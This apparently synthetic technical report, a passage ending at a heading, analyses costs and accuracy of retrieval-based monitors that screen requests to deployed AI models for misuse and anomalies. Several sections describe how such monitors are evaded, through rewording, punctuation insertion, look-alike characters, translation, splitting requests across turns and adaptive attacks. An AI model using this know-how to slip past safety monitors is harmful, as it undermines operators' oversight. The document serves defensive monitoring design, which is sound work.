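# Costs and accuracy tradeoffs of retrieval-based monitoring for frontier model deployments

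## What the monitor compares and what it must achieve

Retrieval-based monitoring screens the requests that people send to a deployed AI model. The operator stores texts as vectors, which are lists of numbers, then converts each incoming request into a vector and finds the stored vectors closest to it. A request is suspicious if it very closely matches an entry in a store of known misuse, such as requests for help with breaking into computer networks, or if it has no close match in a store of ordinary traffic.

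The lookup is an old technique that search engines and recommendation systems depend on, and statisticians have long used distance to neighbours to find outliers. AI companies might want it because an operator can cover a new kind of misuse by adding a few examples to the store, without training anything. But frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, receive billions of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, so the monitor has to check every request cheaply and very rarely raise a false alarm.

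A query is one user request to the deployed model, and the reference pool is the set of stored vectors the monitor compares it with. Misuse matching raises an alarm when a query is close to a stored example of misuse, while anomaly detection raises one when a query is far from every stored example of normal use. In both cases, the operator sets the threshold distance at which the alarm goes off.

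### From text to vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn revises these vectors using information from the surrounding text. A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) take activations from a middle layer, so a query of n tokens yields n vectors of equal length. The deployed model already computes these vectors, so the monitor only has to read them.

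An embedding comes from a separate encoder model, usually much smaller than the deployed model, which reads the whole text and produces a single vector. Running the encoder takes extra compute, but developers train encoders to produce nearby vectors for texts with similar meanings. They don't train activations this way, since the deployed model uses them to produce its answer. Two activations may therefore be close because the texts share a language or format, rather than because their authors want the same thing.

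With activations, the operator must also decide how to reduce many vectors to one. Averaging is the simplest method, but it works badly on long inputs because 50 harmful tokens in a document of 10,000 contribute only 0.5% of the average. Kramár and colleagues found this dilution in their own monitors and avoided it by using the highest token score instead of a weighted average. A retrieval monitor could likewise look up every token separately, but a query of 1,000 tokens would then need 1,000 searches.

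### Measuring closeness

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to any number of dimensions. For two vectors x and y with d numbers each:

distance(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²)

Cosine similarity ignores length and measures only whether two vectors point the same way. It multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the two lengths:

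cosine(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d) / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) have a cosine similarity of 1 although they lie 1.41 apart. If the operator first scales every vector to length 1, both measures rank the pool in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 − 2 × cosine. A cosine similarity of 0.9 then corresponds to a distance of about 0.45.

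The monitor scores a query against a pool by its k-th nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance from the query to the k-th closest stored vector. Misuse matching can use k = 1, since one close example of misuse is enough to justify an alarm. A larger k is safer for anomaly detection. If a few attack requests have slipped into the pool of normal traffic, a single one makes every similar attack look normal when k = 1, while it would take ten when k = 10.

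### A case in two dimensions

Suppose each text's vector had only two numbers, making it a point on a graph. The pool of normal use holds four points: (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). The misuse pool holds two, (6, 1) and (6, 2). Misuse matching raises an alarm if a query is less than 1 away from the nearest misuse point. Anomaly detection, with k = 2, raises an alarm if a query is more than 3 away from the second-nearest normal point. Four queries arrive.

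| Query | Position | Distance to nearest misuse vector | Distance to second-nearest normal vector | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1.5) | 4.03 | 0.50 | none |
| B | (6.3, 1.4) | 0.50 | 4.34 | both |
| C | (2, 7) | 6.40 | 5.10 | anomaly detection |
| D | (2.5, 1.5) | 3.54 | 0.71 | none |

Query A is an everyday question. Query B rewords a known attack request. It differs from the stored point (6, 1) by 0.3 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, so the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Query C resembles nothing in either pool. It could be a new kind of attack or a harmless letter in a language that few users write, and distance alone cannot distinguish the two.

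Both methods miss D because the user phrased a request for help with an attack as routine programming work, which places it among the normal points. Raising the misuse threshold from 1 to 3.6 would catch D, but would also flag any harmless query that fell on that side of the normal cluster. Such overlap is not rare in computer security. Kramár and colleagues chose that field for their tests partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble common and valuable defensive requests.

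### Search recall and detection rate

The literature uses "recall" for two quantities, and both apply to a monitor. The first, search recall, is the share of the true nearest vectors that a search returns. It falls below 100% when the operator saves money with approximate search, which examines only part of the pool or uses compressed copies of the vectors. The second, detection rate, is the share of misuse or anomalous queries that the monitor flags.

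The toy case shows how much search recall and the detection rate can differ. Suppose a search for the two misuse vectors nearest to B finds (6, 2) but misses (6, 1). Search recall is 50%, but the monitor still correctly raises an alarm, because (6, 2) is 0.67 from B, within the threshold. For D, an exact search finds both misuse vectors, so search recall is 100%, but the monitor still misses the attack. When a vendor advertises "99% recall" for its vector database, the figure describes the search and doesn't guarantee any minimum detection rate.

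### The running example

Costs and error counts depend on traffic, vector size and pool size. This report uses a running example with assumed values for all three.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Traffic | 30,000 queries a second, about 2.6 billion a day |
| Vectors | one per query, 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each (8,192 bytes) |
| Small reference pool | 1 million vectors |
| Large reference pool | 100 million vectors |
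| Misuse | one query in 100,000, about 26,000 a day |

The traffic figure is close to what the largest chatbot handled in mid-2025. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports a daily total, confirmed by OpenAI, that works out to about 29,000 prompts a second. The load in late 2026 is probably heavier. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. A newer total is hard to find. OpenAI's usage page, *Signals individual data* (2026), was updated in October and has shares and country rankings but no count of daily messages.

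Google reports tokens instead. Its model APIs, which let other companies' software call its models, handled about 22 billion tokens a minute according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and nearly 32 billion one quarter later according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The later figure is about 530 million tokens a second. That would match the running example if the average request used about 18,000 tokens, counting everything the model processes for it. At 2,000 tokens a request, it would be roughly 270,000 requests a second, nine times the assumed load. The example is therefore fairly modest for one of the largest services. It also spreads the traffic evenly over the day, whereas a real operator has to buy enough hardware for the peak hours.

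The misuse rate is the least certain of these numbers. It depends on what the operator counts as misuse, and an estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low.

### Why most alarms are false

Take a monitor that sounds good on paper. It has a detection rate of 90%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless queries on which it raises an alarm, is 0.1%. Of the 25,920 misuse queries in a day it catches 23,328. The harmless queries number almost 2.592 billion, and 0.1% of those is about 2,592,000. Out of some 2.6 million alarms a day, fewer than 1% are right. In general, with misuse rate p, detection rate t and false-positive rate f:

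share of alarms that are right = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The assumed values give a share of 0.89%. Even a monitor that caught every misuse query would raise it to only 0.99%. A misuse rate ten times as high would raise it to about 8%. Lowering the false-positive rate can raise the share the most.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,592,000 | 0.9% |
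| 0.01% | 259,200 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 25,920 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 2,592 | 90% |

The 0.1% starting point is only slightly too pessimistic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's monitor for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse on live traffic in shadow mode, where it scored exchanges without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of them. At the running example's volume, that would be 1.3 million flags a day. Even if those included all 26,000 misuse queries, only 2% of the flags would be correct.

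These numbers limit what an operator can do with an alarm. Refusing every flagged query would turn away 2.6 million harmless requests a day. Human review is also impractical, since at one minute per alarm it would take about 5,400 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. A more practical design is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor screens all traffic and passes suspicious queries to a more expensive one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the second monitor receives about 30 queries a second instead of 30,000, so it can be slow. The first can be less precise because the second checks the queries it flags. In one of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. The second stage cannot recover a query that never reaches it, so if the first stage detects 90% of misuse, some 2,600 misuse queries a day still get through.

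Counting alarms per account also helps, because someone planning an attack tends to ask more than once. But it helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, because they cluster in certain accounts. For example, a security engineer whose daily work resembles an attack will set off the monitor repeatedly.

Low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. If a developer tests a monitor on 10,000 harmless queries and gets no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At the example's traffic, that would mean nearly 780,000 false alarms a day. Measuring a rate of 0.001% with any precision takes millions of harmless queries, drawn from the traffic the monitor will actually face.

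### What laboratories say they run

Published accounts from the leading laboratories describe probes and classifiers. A probe is a small classifier trained on the deployed model's activations. The simplest probe multiplies an activation by one learned weight vector, which takes about as much arithmetic as comparing a query with one stored vector. Google DeepMind has deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper by Kramár and colleagues that informed this deployment compared several kinds of probe with language models prompted to act as classifiers, but did not include a nearest-neighbour method. Cunningham and colleagues describe a production system at Anthropic whose first stage is a linear probe and whose second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier model. Anthropic calls the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model "separate AI systems that detect potential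 misuse", and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for the next version, describes Fable as the same model as Mythos with classifiers on top. OpenAI's monitor for its Astra model inspects an agent's reasoning and actions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

None of these descriptions mentions looking up each query in a stored pool. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because companies have good reason to hide the details of their safeguards from attackers. But anyone who wants to build a retrieval monitor has no published production system to copy, and the monitor would have to improve on probes, which take almost no compute to run.

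## Matching queries to known misuse

Misuse matching suits an operator that has to react quickly to new attacks. In published tests, it works well when later attacks look like the stored ones, but detection rates can fall below 10% when they don't.

### Building the matcher

The operator first needs a collection of misuse examples. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, took theirs from a public dataset of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (prompts meant to override its instructions). They began with 15,237 prompts labelled unsafe and removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed ones. They also checked each candidate with two guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and kept it if at least one classified it as unsafe. That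 left 13,811 English prompts, which they call a codebook.

Cleaning the stored examples matters because one harmless prompt stored as misuse can cause the monitor to flag every similar query. Duplicates waste storage and distort any method that counts neighbours, since forty copies of one prompt can outnumber all the other examples nearby.

To encode the prompts, Alanova and colleagues used BGE-M3, an open multilingual encoder whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, a quarter as many as in the running example. They scored a query x by its similarity to the closest of the N stored prompts c₁ … c_N:

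s(x) = max over i of cosine(x, cᵢ)

The monitor raises an alarm when s(x) reaches the threshold τ.

Other designs also store harmless examples and let the k nearest neighbours vote. If yᵢ is 1 for a misuse example and 0 for a harmless one, and dᵢ = 1 − cosine(x, cᵢ) is the distance, the score is

s(x) = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ), summed over the k nearest examples

Suppose k = 3, and a query's nearest neighbors are a misuse example at distance 0.1 and harmless examples at 0.2 and 0.25. The weights are the inverse distances, 10, 5 and 4, so the score is 10/19, or 0.53. The misuse example slightly outweighs the two harmless ones combined because it is closer to the query.

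Unlike the maximum, a vote accounts for harmless prompts on the same subject. But it needs a pool with similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A million queries drawn at random from the running example's traffic would include about 10 cases of misuse, so harmless queries would win nearly every vote.

To set the threshold, the operator scores a large sample of harmless queries and picks a value so that only the permitted share of them score above it. Alanova and colleagues permitted 1%, which would mean 26 million false alarms a day in the running example. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, 100 queries in a sample of 10 million harmless ones would score above the threshold.

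Live traffic is a poor source for this sample unless someone first reads the highest-scoring queries and removes the misuse. If one query in 100,000 is misuse, 10 million live queries include about 100 cases, as many as the false alarms the operator wants to permit. If the matcher works, those cases rank highest and push the threshold too high.

### What a fixed pool catches

Alanova and colleagues tried their codebook on four test sets. They also translated the test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using Google Translate and an open translation model. The codebook stayed in English. These are the detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%:

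| Test set | English | Six translated versions |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset that supplied the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| A second prompt-injection dataset | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, a varied set of harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, a broad content-safety dataset | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation reduced detection much less than a change in the kind of misuse did. The second dataset consists largely of attacks that follow familiar templates, and the matcher caught most of them in every language. Aegis covers hate speech, self-harm, violence and many other kinds of misuse that don't resemble jailbreak templates, and the matcher missed more than 93% of its unsafe prompts in every language.

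The low figure for the codebook's own dataset is more surprising. The harmless prompts there must also lie close to the codebook, because keeping false alarms near 1% took a threshold of 0.79 in English, compared with 0.68 on the second dataset. A threshold is therefore reliable only for traffic like that used to set it. An operator who tuned the monitor on the second dataset would get many false alarms on traffic like the first, where even a threshold of 0.725 flagged 28% of harmless prompts.

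One of the paper's most favourable results needs correcting for the same reason. With the matcher filtering prompts to three language models, successful attacks from the first dataset fell by 96.2% on average. The attack counts imply that only about 4 to 14 of every 500 translated prompts got past the filter, so it blocked at least 97%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would have blocked under a quarter of them, so the filtering test must have used a far looser threshold. In another experiment in the paper, a setting that caught 98% of the English attacks also flagged 80% of harmless prompts.

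Many studies report only ROC-AUC, the probability that a random misuse query scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Encoders with similar ROC-AUCs can perform very differently at the low false-positive rates a monitor needs. On the first dataset, machine-translated into Chinese, BGE-M3 had a ROC-AUC of 0.78 and multilingual-e5-large had 0.73. At a false-positive rate of 1%, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% of attacks and multilingual-e5-large caught 4.8%.

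### Matching on activations

An encoder captures little beyond what a text is about. A language model's activations may also carry information about what the user seems to want, and several recent matchers use them. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) requires only 100 stored prompts, 50 allowed and 50 disallowed. The system gives each prompt to a language model after an instruction to classify it, then takes the last token's activation at several layers and holds a separate vote at each.

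Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the formulas. The standard version uses nine evenly spaced layers and k = 13. Within each layer l, the 13 nearest examples vote by the distance-weighted formula above, which gives a score s_l(x). The layer scores then combine as

s(x) = Σ α_l s_l(x), where α_l = exp(J_l) / Σ exp(J_m)

J_l is the squared distance between the average allowed and average disallowed activation in layer l, divided by the spread within the two groups, so layers that separate the groups well count for more. The system also takes a separate vote using a small sentence encoder. If one of the two results is clearly further from 0.5, the system uses that one. Otherwise, it blends them.

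*kNNGuard* (2026), by Mindgard, the company that developed the method, reports an average F1 score of 87.4% across six kinds of task. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. Two fine-tuned guard models from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 82.7% and 79.2%, but Mindgard tested each only on the tasks it was meant for, so the averages are not fully comparable. kNNGuard took about 47 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 126 and 455 for the guard models. Building the pool took 8 seconds, while fine-tuning the same base model on about 13,900 prompts took seven hours.

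kNNGuard's accuracy is less impressive by a monitor's standards. Its false-positive rate and miss rate add up to 26.3% on average. It did best at spotting prompts that were off-topic for a coding or medical assistant, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.9%. In the running example, a 0.9% rate would still mean 23 million false alarms a day. It did worse on jailbreaks, prompt injections and general safety.

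Search can account for very little of the 47 milliseconds. Comparing a prompt with 100 examples in nine layers takes about 2.3 million multiplications if each activation has 2,560 numbers, as in the models Ronchetti used. A model with four billion parameters needs more than a thousand times as many to process a single token. A monitor that read the deployed model's own activations would avoid most of this computation. But the deployed model answers the query without kNNGuard's classification instruction, which Mindgard found can make the two groups easier to separate. The instruction is optional, so an operator could test a monitor that uses the deployed model's activations without it.

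Long prompts are harder to classify. Ronchetti ran kNNGuard on Aegis with two small open models. The ROC-AUC of the activation score fell from 0.74 for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.55, close to guessing, for those above 1,000. The last token's activation shifts as a text gets longer, so a long harmless prompt no longer resembles a short one. Representing a long text as one vector also dilutes any harmful passage, as averaging does.

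A separate pool of long examples raised the figure to 0.72. Reading the activation at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.83. But each of those activations needs its own lookup, so an 18,000-token request would need 70 lookups, and 30,000 such requests a second would need 2.1 million lookups a second.

The codebook of Alanova and colleagues did worst on Aegis, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.62 in English. On Aegis's short prompts, the full kNNGuard system reached 0.81 with one model and 0.75 with the other, using 100 examples from Aegis's training set. The samples, encoders and scoring rules all differed, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that a hundred relevant examples can be more useful than thirteen thousand less relevant ones.

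### Matching on neighbour ranks

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, observe that a jailbreak usually wraps a plainly malicious request in other text. The jailbreak's activation lies among those of malicious prompts at some layers of the model and among those of harmless prompts at others. An attacker can target the single layer that a detector monitors, so Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) tracks the query's activation across all layers.

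MTK uses a pool of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, none of them jailbreaks. In each layer, it sorts the pool by distance from the query and averages the ranks of the 10 nearest harmless prompts, which is more stable than using only the nearest one. The nearest harmless prompt has rank 3, for example, if two malicious prompts are closer to the query. This gives the query a list with one number per layer. An outlier detector trained on the lists of harmless prompts then scores the query's list, and the operator sets the threshold so that a chosen share of harmless prompts exceeds it.

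On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 5%. It flagged 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Zhang and colleagues also tested it against attackers who know the detector and optimise their prompts against it. MTK still caught 76% of these attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model. Four other detectors that read internal signals caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks tailored to them.

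This is the best evidence that neighbour-based methods can resist a determined attacker, but it comes from small models that were about three years old. A false-positive rate of 5% would also mean 130 million false alarms a day in the running example. MTK would be awkward to scale, too. A rank depends on how many malicious examples are closer than the harmless ones, which is easy to count among 1,600 vectors. But in a pool of a million, a search that returns only the nearest 50 vectors doesn't show whether the first harmless example is 60th or 6,000th.

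### Distances against a trained classifier

Anyone with labelled examples of misuse and normal use could train a classifier on them instead of searching them. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, compared the two approaches on the same embeddings. They first fine-tuned a small encoder so that harmful texts moved closer to one another and away from harmless ones. For the distance method, they grouped the examples of each class into 4 to 12 clusters and stored only the cluster centres, or prototypes. With d_h as the cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b the distance to the nearest harmless one, the score is

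p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((d_h − d_b) / T))

where T controls how sharply the score reacts. Only the difference between the distances matters, so a text far from everything can still count as harmless. The rival classifier works like the simplest kind of probe, but on embeddings.

| Test set | ROC-AUC, classifier | ROC-AUC, prototype distance |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (prompts) | 0.9874 | 0.9860 |
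| WildJailbreak (adversarial prompts) | 0.9906 | 0.9900 |
| BeaverTails (questions with answers) | 0.8938 | 0.8772 |

The classifier did slightly better on all three test sets. On a fourth, made up of enciphered attacks, the distance method had a very slightly higher ROC-AUC. But at the thresholds Qiu and Li chose, the distance method missed 9.9% of harmful prompts and the classifier missed 1.2%, while both had false-positive rates of about 11%.

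The distance method needed 66% to 75% fewer labels than the classifier, because the classifier used its own training set. But the distance method still relied on training, since fine-tuning the encoder on labelled data had raised its accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points. When Qiu and Li tested both detectors on datasets neither had been tuned on, the distance method was 1.6 points more accurate on average. Its mean false-positive rate was 33%, against 47% for the classifier, so neither would have been usable.

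*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) makes a stronger claim for prototypes. It describes a moderator that measures distances between activations, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction, and reports better results than the best guard models, which are separate language models that cost far more to run. For an operator who already has probes, the comparison by Qiu and Li is more relevant. It gives no reason to expect distances to be more accurate than probes once there are enough labels, so the case for matching has to rest on the period before then.

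### Adding new misuse without retraining

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system tested at Meta that retrieves the two safe and two unsafe examples nearest to a query. A fine-tuned language model reads these examples alongside the query before giving a verdict. The team measured PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the detection rate. On I2P++, a set of prompts for image generators that differed from the training data, the system scored 0.229. Adding 1,691 examples to its library of 7,050 raised the score to 0.791 without any change to the model.

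The new examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts, so this shows how well the system handles a kind of misuse that the operator has already seen. Chen and colleagues also swapped all the safe and unsafe labels in the original library. The verdict changed for 99.5% of safe prompts but only 12.3% of unsafe ones, which they attributed to the base model's safety training. An operator could therefore add a prohibition through the library much more easily than remove one. A plain distance matcher doesn't have this problem, because deleting an entry stops the alarms it caused.

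The main production case comes from TikTok, which needs to find harmful videos in trends that appear suddenly. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a few known videos of a trend, called seeds. Moderators supply some seeds, and others come from dense clusters of new videos or from earlier seeds whose matches were usually right. The system scores each new video by its highest cosine similarity to any seed, the same rule as in the codebook study. Depending on the score, it may restrict the video or send it for review. It also tracks how often the top matches are right and adjusts seeds and thresholds accordingly.

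Liang and colleagues first tested retrieval on 25 past trends of 200 to 20,000 videos each, using 5% of each trend as seeds. Retrieval had a PR-AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for a classifier that had not seen the trends. They then checked three trends on the live platform by hand, and retrieval found 96% to 100% of the items while the classifier found 1% to 2%. With retrieval, TikTok could cover a new trend within one day, while a new version of the classifier took five days on average. The cost of handling trends fell by more than 80%.

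The TikTok deployment is the strongest published deployment evidence for matching. Its gain in speed probably carries over to text, but its detection rates may not. The three live trends had only 141, 120 and 225 items. People who join a video trend also copy one another openly, whereas someone attacking a language model can reword a request until it gets through, and the TikTok tests included no such attacker. The 25 past trends had at least one harmful video for every 50 others. At that ratio, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 95% of alarms are correct, compared with less than 1% in the running example.

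The system also needed a very good encoder. TikTok trained its own on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels, which took 20 days on 32 GPUs. Trends can be added without more training only because of this earlier training. The encoder learned from the labels which videos share a risk, not just which look alike. Qiu and Li did something similar for text on a much smaller scale.

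### What matching can miss

Rewording a query is the easiest way to evade a matcher, and even crude spelling changes can work. With the enlarged library, Class-RAG's PR-AUC on I2P++ fell from 0.79 to 0.32 when Chen and colleagues inserted punctuation inside words, and to 0.55 when they replaced letters with similar-looking characters. Changing the case of letters did not lower it. An operator can strip stray punctuation before encoding but can't undo a paraphrase that presents an attack as routine work, like query D in the two-dimensional example.

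Translation seems easier to handle. With a multilingual encoder, the codebook lost between 4 and 13 percentage points on the templated attacks. The test covered only machine translation and three widely spoken languages, so it is weak evidence about rare languages, slang or ciphers, for which encoders have had less training text.

An attacker can also split a request over several turns so that no single message resembles a stored example. Qiu and Li tested this with conversations that spread enciphered instructions over successive messages, counting a conversation as flagged if any turn was flagged. When the distance method scored each message alone, it missed 6.3% of harmful conversations and flagged 51% of harmless ones. When it scored everything the user had written so far, those figures fell to 4.2% and 22%. However, scoring the whole history makes the inputs longer, which brings back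 the problem that Ronchetti found.

Harmless text on a dangerous subject causes the opposite error, a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief might use almost the same words. This error is not limited to matching. When Zhang and colleagues tested existing detectors, one that uses a language model as the judge flagged 4% of ordinary prompts but 55% of harmless prompts with alarming words. Storing such prompts as harmless neighbours can help, and they make up a quarter of MTK's harmless pool, but storing them does not help when the query itself is ambiguous. In BeaverTails, the same question can be safe or unsafe depending on the answer, which a query-only monitor does not have.

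### From a hundred examples to a million

These matchers store between 100 and about 14,000 examples, while the small pool in the running example has a million. The published tests give some evidence about whether misuse clusters together in a given vector space, but they don't show how a much larger pool would behave.

Under the maximum-similarity rule, adding an example can never lower a query's score. With a fixed threshold, both the detection rate and the false-positive rate can only stay the same or rise. Alanova and colleagues measured this by comparing a random quarter of their codebook with the whole, on English prompts:

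| Test set | Detection rate, quarter → full | False-positive rate, quarter → full |
|---|---|---|
| The codebook's own dataset | 95% → 98% | 63% → 80% |
| Second prompt-injection dataset | 82% → 94% | 0.7% → 1.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 62% → 80% | 28% → 55% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 17% → 29% | 5.5% → 11.8% |

False alarms grew by a larger factor than detections on all four, but by less than fourfold, because neighbouring examples often flag the same harmless queries. The comparison doesn't show whether the larger pool is better, since a lower threshold would also have raised both rates. Testing that would require resetting the threshold at each pool size and comparing detection rates at an equal false-positive rate. Class-RAG improved steadily as its library grew, but it uses a language model to judge the neighbours, so an extra example doesn't automatically raise the score.

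The more examples a pool stores, the fewer false alarms each one can cause without exceeding a given false-positive rate. If each example alone would flag a share q of harmless queries, a pool of N examples has a false-positive rate of at most N × q. It reaches that limit when no harmless query matches more than one example. Suppose the operator in the running example wants a false-positive rate of 0.001%, or 25,920 false alarms a day. In the worst case, each example could cause at most about two false alarms a day in a pool of 13,811, and only one every 39 days in a pool of a million. An operator who didn't want to lower the detection rate would have to find and remove the examples that exceed their share, and would need weeks of traffic to identify many of them.

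The test sets are too small to show whether any matcher meets such a target. JailbreakBench has 100 harmless prompts, so a single false positive is a rate of 1%. The pools are also small enough for a computer to compare a query with every stored vector, so most of these results don't include errors from approximate search, which become a concern in large pools.

An operator may not need a million misuse examples. TikTok used between 10 and 1,000 seeds per trend in its tests and gained little from raising the share of seeds above 10%. A few thousand well-chosen examples for each kind of misuse, with a separate threshold for each kind, would keep search compute low and make it easier to trace a false alarm to the entry that caused it.

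## Detecting queries unlike normal traffic

Misuse matching can't catch an attack unlike any example in its pool. Anomaly detection might, because it needs only examples of normal use. In published tests, it often ranks attacks as more unusual than ordinary prompts. But harmless queries can be unusual too, and at a large service they far outnumber attacks, so anomaly scores are better for choosing which queries to review than for blocking them.

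### Three anomaly scores

The simplest score is r_k, the distance from the query's vector to its k-th nearest neighbour, with all vectors scaled to length 1. As in misuse matching, the operator sets the threshold using a separate sample of harmless queries.

The score works because r_k is large where the pool is sparse. For N stored vectors of d numbers each and a constant c that depends only on d:

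density near x ≈ k / (c · N · r_k^(d−1))

Local outlier factor (LOF) also allows for some kinds of traffic being more uniform than others. Suppose one company's software sends nearly identical requests, whose vectors lie 0.1 apart, while requests for short stories lie 0.5 apart. A query 0.5 from its neighbours is odd beside the first group and ordinary beside the second, yet r_k is 0.5 in both places. LOF compares the density around the query with the density around its neighbours:

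reach(x, o) = the larger of distance(x, o) and r_k(o)

density(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, o) over the k nearest neighbours o)

LOF(x) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(x)

The first step stops a very close neighbour from inflating the density. A score near 1 means that the query's region is about as dense as its neighbours' regions. In the example, the query's density is 1/0.5 = 2. Its LOF is 5 beside the software requests, which have a density of 10, and 1 beside the stories, which have a density of 2. The formula breaks when there are more than k identical copies of a request, because their density is infinite.

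Mahalanobis distance replaces the pool with two summaries, its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together:

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query is from the mean of normal traffic, in standard deviations. If normal vectors have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along the other, a query 3 away from the mean scores 1 along the first axis and 6 along the second. The monitor doesn't have to search stored queries. The formula treats normal traffic as a single oval cloud, so if half the normal queries lie near (0, 0) and half near (10, 0), a query at (5, 0) gets the lowest possible score although it is far from all of them. Fitting a separate mean to each cluster helps. The operator also needs more examples than each vector has numbers, since otherwise the covariance matrix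 Σ has no inverse.

In the running example, if the monitor compares each query with the whole pool, the three scores require:

| Score | Storage | Multiplications per query |
|---|---|---|
| k-th neighbour, small pool | 8.2 GB | 4.1 billion |
| k-th neighbour, large pool | 819 GB | 410 billion |
| LOF, large pool | 820 GB | 410 billion |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.07 GB | 17 million |

Mahalanobis distance takes about as much arithmetic as comparing the query with 4,096 stored vectors, however many examples went into the mean and covariance. LOF adds little computation to each query because the operator computes the stored vectors' densities in advance. For the large pool, computing those densities takes 100 million searches, as many as the monitor runs on 56 minutes of live traffic. Each new entry also changes the densities of the vectors around it.

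### From images to text

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, introduced the k-th neighbour score for vectors from deep networks. They stored the vectors that an image classifier computed for its training images, then tested whether the score could pick out images from other datasets. Their results convert to these detection rates at a false-positive rate of 5%:

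| Normal images | Classifier training | k-th neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | standard | 71% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive | 89% | 83% |
| ImageNet (about 1.3 million) | standard | 45% | 13% |
| ImageNet | contrastive | 62% | 37% |

Contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of similar images together, improved detection with both scores. LOF caught 60% on CIFAR-10 with contrastive training, well behind the other two. When the vectors were not scaled to length 1, the k-th neighbour score caught almost nothing on ImageNet, because the classifier gave normal images longer vectors, which put them far from one another.

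The averages combine very different results for different kinds of anomaly. On ImageNet with contrastive training, the k-th neighbour score caught 84% of close-up photos of textures but only 41% of photos of places, which look more like the normal images. Mahalanobis distance was less consistent. With standard training on CIFAR-10, it beat the k-th neighbour score on three of five test sets but missed 84% of the anomalies in another.

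Later work found that the encoder matters at least as much as the score. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) looked for unfamiliar objects in driving scenes by comparing each small region of an image with 100,000 stored vectors. With an older convolutional encoder, neighbour distance had an average precision of 28%, about the same as a score computed from the network's own outputs. With a transformer, neighbour distance reached 79% and the output score reached 56%.

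Results on text benchmarks are similar. In *Text-ADBench* (2025), which covers eight datasets, neighbour distance on language-model embeddings had the best average score of all the methods, though it did not win on every dataset. Detectors that train their own neural network did no better than the simple ones. In *TAD-Bench* (2025), neighbour distance scored 0.90 on one dataset and 0.32 on another, even with the same embedding model.

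### Anomalies inside "quirky" models

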